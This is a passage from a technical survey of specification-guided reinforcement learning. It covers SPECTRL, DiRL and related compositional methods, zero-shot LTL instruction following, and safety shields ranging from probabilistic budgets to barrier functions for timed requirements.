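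A reviewer raised this before publication and suggested adding some history to the TLTL agent's state, according to NeurIPS's reviews of *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). The thesis, four years later, still compares SPECTRL with a TLTL agent that has no memory. The unshaped version has the same memory and networks as SPECTRL, so comparing the two shows that partial credit matters. But the unshaped version gives every unfinished run the same score, which is the least helpful alternative to a shaped score. An agent with SPECTRL's memory and TLTL's score would have tested the shaping formula much better.

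### The same reward with and without memory

Eappen and Jagannathan ran the complementary experiment, training teams of agents on the same shaped reward with and without access to the monitor state. They extended SPECTRL to teams, where some goals require all the agents to be in place at once, and gave each agent its own copy of the monitor. The table gives the satisfaction percentage at the end of training. The first five tasks used three agents and the last used eight.

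| Task | With monitor state | Without |
|---|---|---|
| meet at (5, 0), then at (0, 0) | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| the same, then meet at (3, 0) | 99.1 | 0 |
| reach (5, 0) separately, then meet at (0, 0) and at (3, 0) | 97.6 | 94.8 |
| reach (3, 0) or (5, 10) separately, then do the previous task | 97.3 | 0 |
| the third task in three dimensions | 98.5 | 0 |
| retreat and shoot by turns in the game StarCraft II | 86.8 | 0 |

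On four of the six tasks, the shaped reward was useless to agents without the monitor state. Memory therefore probably accounts for much of SPECTRL's lead over TLTL on the long sequences, though this evidence comes from teams rather than a single robot. Teams also use the monitor to coordinate, so some of its benefit to them may not come from memory.

Memory doesn't explain every row either. The second and third tasks visit the same three points in the same order, and differ only in whether the agents must be at the first point together. Without the monitor state, the teams scored 0 on one and almost 95 on the other. The published spread covers repeated evaluations, so it's unclear whether retraining would have given the same contrast.

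### Where the partial credit misleads

The closeness term depends on the distance the designer chooses. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked what happens when a wall stands between the robot and its goal. Once the robot has driven up to the wall, it can improve its score only by finding a way round, which may require moving away from the goal for many steps.

The navigation tasks contain an obstacle, but they hardly test this. At (5, 3), just below the obstacle, the robot is 7 units from (5, 10), measuring distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. It can move up to 7 units sideways without increasing that distance, so it can go around the obstacle without a penalty. A long wall or a dead end would be a harder test.

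Predicates that cover too large an area cause a different problem. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal. Part of the region is a trap that the robot can't leave. A SPECTRL reward gives the same depth credit for entering the region anywhere, so it doesn't steer the robot away from the trap.

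AutoSpec looks for the part of a specification where a trained agent keeps failing and tightens it. It can cut a trap out of a region, shrink the safe area to exclude places where runs went wrong, add a waypoint, or open an alternative route through places that the specification already names. Any run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, but the new one may rule out some acceptable runs to make the task easier to learn.

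An agent can choose the wrong subtask even when every region is well drawn. A 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describes a warehouse robot that has to visit either the top or the bottom corner and then a goal that it can reach directly only from the top corner. A typical reward function gives about the same reward for either corner. If the robot learns the way to the bottom corner first, it may never find the way to the goal.

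SPECTRL's formula has this weakness because both corners are at the same depth in the monitor. The problem gets worse as a task has more choices in sequence. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that SPECTRL's performance dropped quickly as such tasks got longer, even though its agent had the memory that the TLTL agent lacked.

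## Can the parts of a task be learned separately?

A robot that has to pass through one of two corners can't tell which is better until it knows how hard the next leg will be from each. DiRL, designed by Jothimurugan and colleagues in 2021, estimates this during training. It splits a SPECTRL specification into subtasks, trains a policy for each, measures how often each policy succeeds, and searches for the chain of policies most likely to complete the whole task.

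### From a formula to a route

DiRL first turns the specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space, and each edge is a subtask: "get from this region to that one while staying safe". The graph is built like SPECTRL's task monitor, except that "ensuring" adds a safety condition to every edge instead of adding a register.

The graph describes the task but not the environment. In one test with nine rooms, the robot has to visit the top-left or bottom-right corner, then the top-right one. As with the warehouse robot in the previous section, only one of the two options, the top-left corner, leads directly to the next goal. The graph still has an edge from both corners because the formula doesn't mention walls. Only training can show that the edge from the bottom-right corner is useless.

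If the policy for an edge succeeds with probability P, the edge costs −log P. Adding these costs along a route amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the cheapest route is the one with the highest product. To find it, DiRL uses a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the search from the cheapest vertex it hasn't yet processed. Suppose the robot can reach its goal through region A or region B:

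| Route | First edge | Second edge | Whole route | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80 |
| through B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.36 + 0.22 = 0.58 |

A greedy learner compares only the first edges and heads for A. DiRL also extends its search from A first, because A has a cost of 0.11 and B has a cost of 0.36, and finds a route to the goal with a total cost of 0.80. Since B's cost is still below 0.80, DiRL extends the search from B next, finds a route with a total cost of 0.58 and chooses it.

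DiRL trains the policy for an edge only when its search reaches the vertex where the edge begins. By then it has policies that lead to that vertex, so it can start training from the states in which the robot arrives. The measured success rate then applies to the situations the policy will face in use. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the chained policies satisfy the specification with a probability of at least the product of their true success rates.

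The proof doesn't show that DiRL finds the best route. Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed edge weights, but here an edge's weight depends on how the robot reached the start of that edge. Suppose one way into region C succeeds with probability 0.9 but leaves the robot in a far corner, where the next policy succeeds half the time. A second way succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the robot beside the exit, where the next policy would succeed with probability 0.9. The second way is better overall, at 0.72 against 0.45, but DiRL keeps only the first because it is more likely to reach C, and never trains the next policy from where the second way leaves the robot.

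### Robustness inside each edge

Quantitative scores still help train the individual policies. DiRL could simply reward the robot for completing a subtask, but its experiments used a shaped reward. At every step, the robot receives the margin of the target predicate, plus the margin of the safety predicate if that is negative. A robot 3 units from q has a margin of 1 − 3 = −2 for "reach q". If it is also half a unit inside an obstacle, its reward is −2.5. The safety margin must therefore become negative inside an obstacle, and SPECTRL's original margin for "avoid" does not.

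The reward is again a sum of margins, and a short cut through an obstacle can earn more than a long detour. But DiRL chooses its route by each policy's success rate, not its reward. If a policy learns from this reward to cut through the obstacle, the success rate of that edge falls and the search favours another route, if there is one.

### The 2021 experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with SPECTRL, two learning methods for reward machines (QRM and HRM), an agent trained on the TLTL score, and R-AVI. Like DiRL, R-AVI plans over subtasks, but it trains each edge policy several times.

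In the nine rooms, most methods learned to reach either of two corners, or to reach one corner past an obstacle. When the robot had to go on to a third corner and one choice led to a dead end, only DiRL and R-AVI learned the task. When an obstacle also made the correct choice harder at first than the wrong one, only DiRL learned it.

A larger environment had 16 rooms and five specifications of increasing length, which chained such choices together. Over ten training runs each, DiRL learned good policies for all five specifications, while no other method succeeded beyond the second. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. DiRL also learned three tasks with a simulated robot arm that had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a goal. The other methods were ineffective on these tasks.

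SPECTRL is the most informative comparison because it already has memory and a separate network for each monitor state. DiRL adds separate training and a search over routes, though the experiments don't show how much each contributes. DiRL also assumes it can restart the simulation from any state it has visited. On a physical robot, it would have to run the earlier policies before every attempt at a later subtask.

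### When a subtask ends in the wrong place

Training the second policy from the states where the first one actually ends prepares it for those states, but doesn't teach the first policy to end in better ones. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) describes a robot that must visit a red ball and then a blue one. The blue ball is behind a locked door, and the key is in the room where the robot starts. With a policy trained only to reach the red ball, the robot leaves without the key and has to come back for it.

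Learning the parts of a task separately can also lead to mistakes that can't be undone. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to collect a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. Both rooms contain a parcel, but only one has the right tool, and the agent can't go back because the conveyor belts into the rooms run one way. A policy given only the instruction to reach a parcel can't succeed more than 50 percent of the time when both tasks are equally likely.

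A designer could fix this for DiRL by writing the two rooms as alternatives, "(parcel in the left room; hammer) or (parcel in the right room; hammer)", and letting the search choose, but the designer would have to foresee the problem. AutoSpec, from the previous section, can make some repairs of this kind automatically.

Xu and Fekri instead let the policy take later subtasks into account. A planner predicts, in compressed form, the states that would follow each remaining subtask. It then picks the next subtask and estimates the reward for completing the rest. The policy that moves the robot receives the current subtask and an encoding of what comes after it. When the robot completes a subtask, training uses either the policy's or the planner's estimate of future reward, whichever is larger. This passes information about later rewards back quickly, but it also passes back the planner's overestimates.

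On unseen tasks in simulation, this method earned more reward than independently trained skills in all but one simple environment. It also learned faster than LTL2Action, a method that feeds the whole formula to a single policy.

### Spending training steps where they help

DiRL trains each edge for a number of steps the designer fixes in advance. Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that this wastes steps on subtasks that turn out to be hard or unnecessary. In their method, LSTS, the agent practises one subtask briefly, and a "teacher" program updates a running average of the agent's reward on that subtask, then usually picks the subtask with the highest average to practise next. Once a policy succeeds often enough and stops improving, LSTS stops training it and drops any other subtasks that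 lead only to the region the agent can now reach.

The main test was a grid where the agent had to fetch either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. These are averages over ten trials:

| Method | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.72 million | 96% |
| DiRL with LSTS's stopping rule | 4.06 million | 95% |
| DiRL | 5.47 million | 94% |
| QRM | 50 million | 5% |

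LSTS needed half as many steps as DiRL, a much smaller saving than the "orders of magnitude" that Shukla and colleagues claim. About half of the saving came from the stopping rule alone. LSTS also learned faster than the modified DiRL on a simulated wheeled robot and a simulated arm. However, LSTS keeps the first adequate route to each region and may drop a more reliable one before training it.

### Proving that the chain works

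DiRL estimates success rates from sample runs, which can miss rare failures. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replace the estimates with proofs. Their method, CLAPS, trains each edge policy together with a function that assigns a number to every state. The number is at most 1 in the starting region and at least λ in the unsafe region. On average, the number falls at every step until the robot reaches its target.

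A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a 1/λ probability of climbing from 1 to λ. The robot therefore reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/λ, which is 90 percent for λ = 10. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound, about 92 percent in an example with the same λ. The bound holds for every state in the starting region, so it doesn't matter where in that region the previous policy stopped, and the bounds for successive edges can be multiplied.

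CLAPS was tested on nine rooms with random disturbances. A single policy for the whole task sometimes hit the walls, and the verifier could prove nothing about it. CLAPS proved lower bounds on the probability of success of 57.7 to 75.1 percent for individual edges and 33.0 percent for a complete route. The true figure is probably much higher, since none of the plotted runs hit a wall. But the bounds shrink quickly when multiplied, so ten edges at 75 percent each would give less than 6 percent. CLAPS also needs the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances, which DiRL does not.

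### Carrying out formulas the agent has never seen

DiRL, LSTS and CLAPS each train for a single formula known in advance. Their subtasks have the form "reach this, avoid that", so a single policy that accepts any such instruction could carry out new formulas without further training. Recent work on this approach mainly uses plain LTL.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy only its current subgoal. The method builds an automaton for the new formula, lists the subgoals that would make progress, and picks one using learned estimates of success and safety. If the agent takes too long to reach that subgoal, it switches to another. Training treats "avoid" as a constraint on the worst violation over the run. If the size of a violation is the negative of the safety margin, the worst violation is the robustness score of "always safe"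 with its sign reversed.

Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL on 16 unseen formulas in a letter grid and in a simulated world where a robot drives between coloured zones. It averaged 95 to 99 percent success across four groups of tasks. DeepLTL, whose policy receives a whole sequence of subgoals, averaged 76 to 91 percent and did worse on sequences longer than those in its training. GenZ-LTL doesn't have this problem because its policy receives only one subgoal at a time. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that solving subgoals greedily can fail on a task that has a solution.

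Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, measured how much this matters by changing the zone world so that all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. Their method, StructLTL, gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals and uses attention, so later subgoals can change how the policy pursues the current one. The table gives the range of success rates across tasks, with ten training seeds per method.

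| Unseen tasks in the changed zone world | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five other tasks | 18–91% | 85–96% | 92–100% | 93–99% |
| three tasks that need foresight | 28–35% | 78–89% | 49–65% | 92–94% |

Where foresight doesn't matter, pursuing one subgoal at a time works about as well as looking ahead, and GenZ-LTL finished in fewer steps. GenZ-LTL does well partly because it filters the sensor readings down to "things to reach" and "things to avoid". This filter doesn't work in every environment, and without it GenZ-LTL did worse than StructLTL on most tasks.

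StructLTL also had success rates of 80 to 99 percent on ten tasks in a simulated warehouse, where the robot moves crates and vases. It trained on sequences of at most two subgoals but still did well on sequences of up to 12.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for a violation, with no robustness score. Training starts with easy sequences and gradually moves to harder ones. This curriculum serves the same purpose as shaping in SPECTRL, because an agent that begins with short tasks succeeds often enough to learn from a sparse reward.

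Large formulas remain difficult for methods that look ahead, such as DeepLTL, which builds the complete automaton and lists every path to success before it acts. SemLTL, by Abate and colleagues, instead builds each automaton state only when the agent reaches it and labels the state with the part of the formula still to be satisfied. The policy receives numerical features of that label, including an estimate of how much each possible event would help. For "eventually red, and eventually always yellow", the estimate treats the two parts as independent true-or-false statements. One of the four combinations makes both true, so the formula scores 0.25. Once the robot has visited red, the remaining part scores 0.5. The features also show what will matter after the next event, and the agent learned to choose the right conveyor belt using them.

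On letter-grid tasks whose automata had 1,072 states on average, SemLTL succeeded in 91 percent of runs and built about seven states per task. LTL2Action succeeded in 12 percent, and DeepLTL produced no action within ten minutes. On small tasks, SemLTL and DeepLTL performed about equally well. StructLTL uses the same kind of search as DeepLTL to list paths, so it would probably also fail on very large automata.

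## What does a shield guarantee that a reward does not?

A penalty in the reward lowers the expected return of actions that risk a violation, but an agent will still take the risk if it gains enough elsewhere. Suppose a robot receives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into lava. A short route reaches the goal 95 percent of the time and ends in lava otherwise, so its value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A safe route takes 20 steps longer, which reduces its value to about 0.82 with a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent prefers the short route. A penalty of −10 would cut the short route's value to 0.45 and reverse the choice. But the designer has to find a large enough penalty, and the agent has to fall into the lava during training to learn about it.

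A shield stops unsafe actions before they take effect, starting from the first training step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning. The agent still learns from its usual reward, but its safety doesn't depend on how much it has learned.

### Building the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues build shields from safety formulas in LTL. Any violation of a safety formula shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "Always stay clear of the wall" is a safety formula, but "eventually reach the goal", with no deadline, is not, because a robot that has wandered for an hour could still arrive. Such a shield therefore prevents harm but doesn't make the agent finish its task.

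One example is a controller for a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton, which tracks how recently the valve changed and moves to an error state after a violation.
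2. The designer describes the environment in a second, coarse automaton. For the tank, it records how the water level can change.
3. The program combines the two automata into a game, in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the next action. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. The program finds the winning region, which contains every state from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in this region.

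The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. If the shield acted only when the tank was full, it would be too late to close the valve.

The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues assumes that the environment stays within the model, so the guarantee no longer holds once the environment departs from it. For example, if the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the shield will still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank can overflow.

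### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, so the learning algorithm must be able to work with a list that changes. (Programmers call this list an action mask, which is unrelated to one requirement masking another.) A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training.

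With a post-shield, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from an action that the shield overrode. Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. Training can attach a penalty to "open", or it can credit "open" with the reward that came from keeping the valve closed. With the penalty, the agent may learn to avoid "open", but this isn't guaranteed. With the credit, it has no reason to stop choosing "open". Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

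In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) warn that replacing actions can bias what the agent learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) also warns that a shield that rejects actions may keep the agent from learning the best policy, even if the shield has perfect information about safety. It proposes building the probability that each action is safe into the policy, so that training takes it into account.

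### A limit on risk

In many environments, almost every useful action carries some risk, so a shield that allows no risk blocks most of the actions the agent would otherwise choose. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested such a shield in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. It allowed only 2 percent of the actions chosen by an agent trained purely for reward.

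The alternative is to set a threshold for risk. This requires a model with probabilities. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state s. A program can compute it by starting with 1 in the violating states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly updating each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

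where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the chance of a violation if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible from then on.

Suppose action a keeps the run safe with probability 0.90 and action b with probability 0.98, provided the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A shield with a threshold of 0.95 allows only b. With a threshold of 0.99, neither action would pass, and the shields of Pranger and Könighofer would allow the least risky one, b.

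The threshold limits the risk at each step but not over the whole run. The figure of 0.98 assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after b, but the shield may allow another action with the same risk at the next step. If each of 50 steps independently carried b's risk, the run would stay safe with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. To keep 95 percent of such runs safe, the designer would have to limit the risk to about 0.1 percent per step, which would rule out b.

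In a power-management task, Heck and colleagues found that an unshielded agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479, while the specification allowed 0.01. With a shield that limited the risk added at each step, the probability was still 0.479, because the shield let through practically every action.

### A budget for the whole run

It is hard to limit the risk of a whole run without blocking acceptable policies. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin, and after either result the agent can take a safe action or one that certainly causes a violation. At most half of all runs may end in a violation, so the agent may take the bad action after heads or tails, but not both. If the coin lands heads and the agent chooses the bad action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. Blocking the action may interfere with an acceptable policy, but allowing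 it after both results lets every run fail. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for risk limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield whose decisions depend only on the history and the current choice can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone.

Requiring the agent to commit before the toss solves the problem. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a budget for the probability of a violation. Along with each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and no state may get a budget below its V(s). In the coin example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to heads and 0 to tails, or the reverse, and the shield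 then blocks the bad action wherever the budget is 0.

For action b, suppose the 2 percent risk is immediate and the agent can stay perfectly safe afterwards. With an initial budget of 0.05, the agent can take b once and keep a budget of (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98 ≈ 0.031. A second b leaves about 0.011, too little for a third. The agent observes its remaining budget as one more piece of memory.

In simulated tests with limits between 0.1 and 5 percent, agents trained with this shield and PPO stayed within the limit throughout training. They also earned much more reward than agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty for violations as it learns, or with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update. The shield slowed learning in two grids where the direct route to the goal crossed lava. Plain PPO learned that route almost at once, while the shielded agent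 had to find a way around.

### When the probabilities are unknown

The budget works only if the shield has the right probabilities, which designers rarely know. They can estimate these from data, but an estimate can understate the risk. If action b causes a violation in 2 of 100 trials, the estimated risk is 2 percent, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. With 20 violations in 1,000 trials, the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 3.1 percent.

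In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield from such intervals. They combine the formula's automaton with the model and compute the lowest achievable risk, assuming an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. The budget rule also uses these worst-case probabilities. With a risk limit of 5 percent, b would fail after 100 trials and pass after 1,000. In a full model, the intervals must be wider than in this example because the stated confidence must cover all the transitions together.

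The method requires samples of every action in every state, from earlier data or a simulator, and a finite model of whatever matters for safety. Sampling cannot prove that an unseen event is impossible, so the designer must also know which transitions can occur, or a minimum probability for those that do.

Under these assumptions, every policy the shield permits provably satisfies the specification with at least the required probability. This soundness guarantee holds during and after training, with the confidence chosen for the intervals. The shield is also provably near-optimal, in that for any policy that is safe under the worst-case probabilities, it permits one that earns almost as much reward. As data accumulate and the intervals shrink, the loss compared with the best safe policy in the real environment goes to zero. For a finite number of samples, the bound on this loss may be too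 loose to be informative. Without discounting, the bound depends on how long a run can take to settle into safety or violation, and the general limit on that time grows exponentially with the number of states.

Unlike soundness, near-optimality also requires each history in the simplified safety model to match only one history in the real environment. One of the test environments breaks this condition because its safety model leaves out a data buffer that fills and empties at random.

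The experiments covered six environments: two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game. They used an overall confidence of 95 percent and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required satisfaction probability wherever they could be built. Shields based on point estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents often earned high rewards. With few samples, robust shields, by contrast, made agents overcautious, and in the version of Pacman with slippery movement the intervals were too wide to build a shield. With more data, rewards came close to those of a shield that used the true probabilities.

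The soundness proof is stronger evidence of safety than these tests. Four of the six specifications required only a 50 percent chance of staying safe, and each evaluation used 15 episodes, too few to distinguish a 95 percent chance from a 99 percent chance. The bomb grid has 225 cells and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each action in each cell requires 22.5 million samples, including samples of the dangerous actions. That is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot.

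Other methods try to work without a model. *ProSh* (2025) trains a critic to estimate risk, and its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Its theory focuses on deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, because earlier logic shields without a full model look only one or a few steps ahead. In simulated navigation, this made training considerably safer than a step-by-step shield did, with similar task performance. Both methods are subject to errors in a learned estimate instead of errors in a model.

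### Training with and without a shield

Shields have been rare in practice partly because they require specialist software. Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a Python library that computes the risk of every action and connects the shield to standard training programs. It also writes the model automatically for a set of grid environments.

They trained agents with PPO in two of these environments and averaged five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With pre-shields at risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling throughout training.

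In the second environment, an opponent patrolled the grid. The agent earned 1 at the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 per step. The shield assumed the worst possible behaviour by the opponent and had a threshold of 0. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. Without the shield, the agent's rewards stayed low and it kept getting caught.

Here, only the zero threshold limits the risk over a whole run. The other two apply to each step, so the few falls into lava are expected. The unshielded agents had a single penalty of −1, and a larger one might have reduced their violations. In the patrol task, the shield clearly also helped the agent learn, since the agent no longer had to discover by trial and error how to avoid capture.

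TempestPy lists every state of the model, which restricts it to small state spaces. Leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety makes the model much smaller. In the Pacman game of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 28 cells can hold coins, which allows about 268 million coin patterns for each arrangement of Pacman and the ghost. Without the coins, the safety model has 4,624 states. Checking an action against a finished shield is fast, and even the slowest shield that Heck and colleagues timed handled about 700 checks per second. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, someone has to divide the space into a finite number of states, and a finer division makes the model grow quickly.

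### Repairing a shield that blocks the task

A shield can also fail by leaving the agent with no allowed action, or with none that leads to its goal. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with specifications that combine assumptions about the environment with guarantees that the agent must meet as long as the assumptions hold. The guarantees can require progress, such as "always eventually clear the water".

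In the paper's main example, a pump in a mine must run after the water gets high but stay off after methane appears, because running it could then cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield has no valid action.

When a monitor detects a broken assumption, it pauses the agent, and a program weakens the assumptions to fit what happened. If no controller can meet the guarantees under the weaker assumptions, the program weakens the guarantees too. It then builds a new shield. For the pump, the program changed the rule to "run after high water unless there is methane". Clearing the water also required a new assumption, that methane is repeatedly absent for two steps in a row. Otherwise, methane could stay forever and keep the pump from ever running.

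Georgescu and colleagues trained agents with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) while the original assumption held, then tested them after it stopped holding. The results are averages over ten seeds.

| Method | Reward after the change | Met the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with a fixed shield for both rules | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with a repaired shield | −765 | 100% |
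| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The fixed shield, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had all complied perfectly during training, so success in training did not predict the failure. The repaired shield reduced reward only slightly compared with the fixed one, and it left the agent enough freedom to do much better than a controller that simply follows the repaired rules.

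The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. After training, oxygen began to run out twice as fast once it fell below a certain level. The fixed shield failed in every evaluation, while the repaired one kept the submarine from running out of oxygen by giving up goals at depths the submarine could no longer reach safely. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also never ran out of oxygen, but they played so cautiously that they scored about 20 points, against 59 with the repaired shield. That lead is uncertain, because the test used five seeds and the score of 59 has a standard error of 20.

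These shields keep progress possible but don't enforce it. An agent could leave the pump off whenever the rules permit, so the reward still has to make it act. The repair also changes what counts as safe. Dropping the methane rule instead would have resolved the logical conflict equally well, but it would have been far more dangerous in a mine. The program states each change as a readable rule that engineers can check, though the repair happens automatically while the system runs.

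Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated repairs can be slow for large specifications. Waiting for a new shield is a bigger problem for a moving car than for a pump. Their method also needs a finite set of true-or-false conditions, and they suggest STL as one way to extend it to continuous dynamics.

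## Can a shield enforce timed requirements, and what is then left for the reward?

To keep a robot from ever hitting a wall, a shield must keep it out of states from which it can't stop in time. "Visit the charger within ten minutes" is harder to enforce, because the robot can drive away from the charger for eight minutes without breaking any rule and then may not be able to get back in the remaining two. Whether an action makes the deadline impossible to meet depends on the robot's distance from the charger, its speed and the time left.

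"Eventually visit the charger" becomes a safety formula when it has a ten-minute deadline, because a missed visit can be detected once the ten minutes have passed. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve to build a shield can therefore handle deadlines in principle, if every state includes a clock. At one step per second, a ten-minute clock multiplies the number of states by about 600, and each further deadline multiplies it again. If the charger moves, the state must also include its position. For a robot with continuous positions, calculating directly whether it can still arrive in time is more practical.

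### Barriers that measure spare time

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, do this with control barrier functions, a standard tool for keeping a system inside a safe set. A control barrier function h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may only choose actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

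where α is a positive constant. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, a robot 4 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, but a robot 1 metre away only at 0.5. The distance can shrink but never drops below zero.

For a deadline, the barrier also depends on time. With one charger to visit, it is

b = τ − (D + vτ) / (u − w)

where τ is the time left, D is the distance to the charger, v is the charger's top speed, u is the robot's top speed, and w is the most that a disturbance such as wind can slow the robot. The charger might drive away the whole time, so D + vτ is the worst-case distance, and b is the robot's spare time.

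Suppose the charger is 200 metres away, u is 2.5 metres per second, and v and w are both 0.5. With ten minutes left, the worst-case distance is 200 + 300 = 500 metres, which takes 250 seconds, so the robot has 350 seconds to spare. If neither the robot nor the charger moves, the spare time runs out when 133 seconds are left. With α = 0.05, the shield starts pushing the robot towards the charger about 20 seconds before that.

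When there are several tasks, a program first looks for an order of visits that can meet every deadline. Each task then gets its own barrier, which subtracts the worst-case travel time for all visits up to and including that task. The smallest barrier controls the robot. Taking the minimum hides the other barriers, as it would in a robustness score, but here that is intended because the tightest deadline should determine the correction. The program removes each target from the list once the robot reaches it. If the next task allows a choice of targets, the program picks the one that leaves the most spare time.

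At each step, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the agent's chosen velocity that satisfies the barrier condition within the speed limit. If no velocity within the limit satisfies the condition, the optimiser relaxes it by an amount ε, which carries a high penalty. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the barrier then never falls below −ε/α, so the robot arrives at most ε/α late. The proof treats ε as a constant, so ε has to be the largest relaxation in the run, which the theorem doesn't bound in advance.

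The method assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, which a car can't. It also needs known limits on the disturbance and on each target's speed, and a starting point from which some order of visits is feasible. It doesn't need the targets' future paths.

In simulation, a robot earned reward for reaching a goal region and staying there under random disturbances. The reward did not mention the timed tasks. In one test, the robot had to visit either of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps:

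always[0,210] eventually[0,90] (charger 1 or charger 2)

The robot satisfied this formula in 99.56 percent of cases during learning. The rate was 95.2 percent on a harder task, which required it to reach one randomly moving target within 60 steps and another between steps 150 and 180, stay 10 steps at each, and visit a charger at least every 110 steps. Most failures were slightly late arrivals, which Yüksel and colleagues regard as equivalent to extending the deadline, although a late arrival would still be a failure for a drone whose battery is empty.

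Both shielded agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to keep leaving the goal region. The comparison doesn't show whether the shield also made learning harder. It may have, because the policy as written receives only the robot's state. The shield's correction also depends on the time left and the targets' positions, so the agent can't predict when the shield will correct its actions.

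### A shield based on measured prediction errors

A shield can also rely on a learned prediction of what will happen next, provided that it allows for errors in that prediction. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) does this for the engine of a simulated F-16. The agent sets the throttle, and the specification requires the airspeed to stay within 5 percent of its target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run. The simulation is simplified, with the aircraft in level flight and only airspeed and engine power changing.

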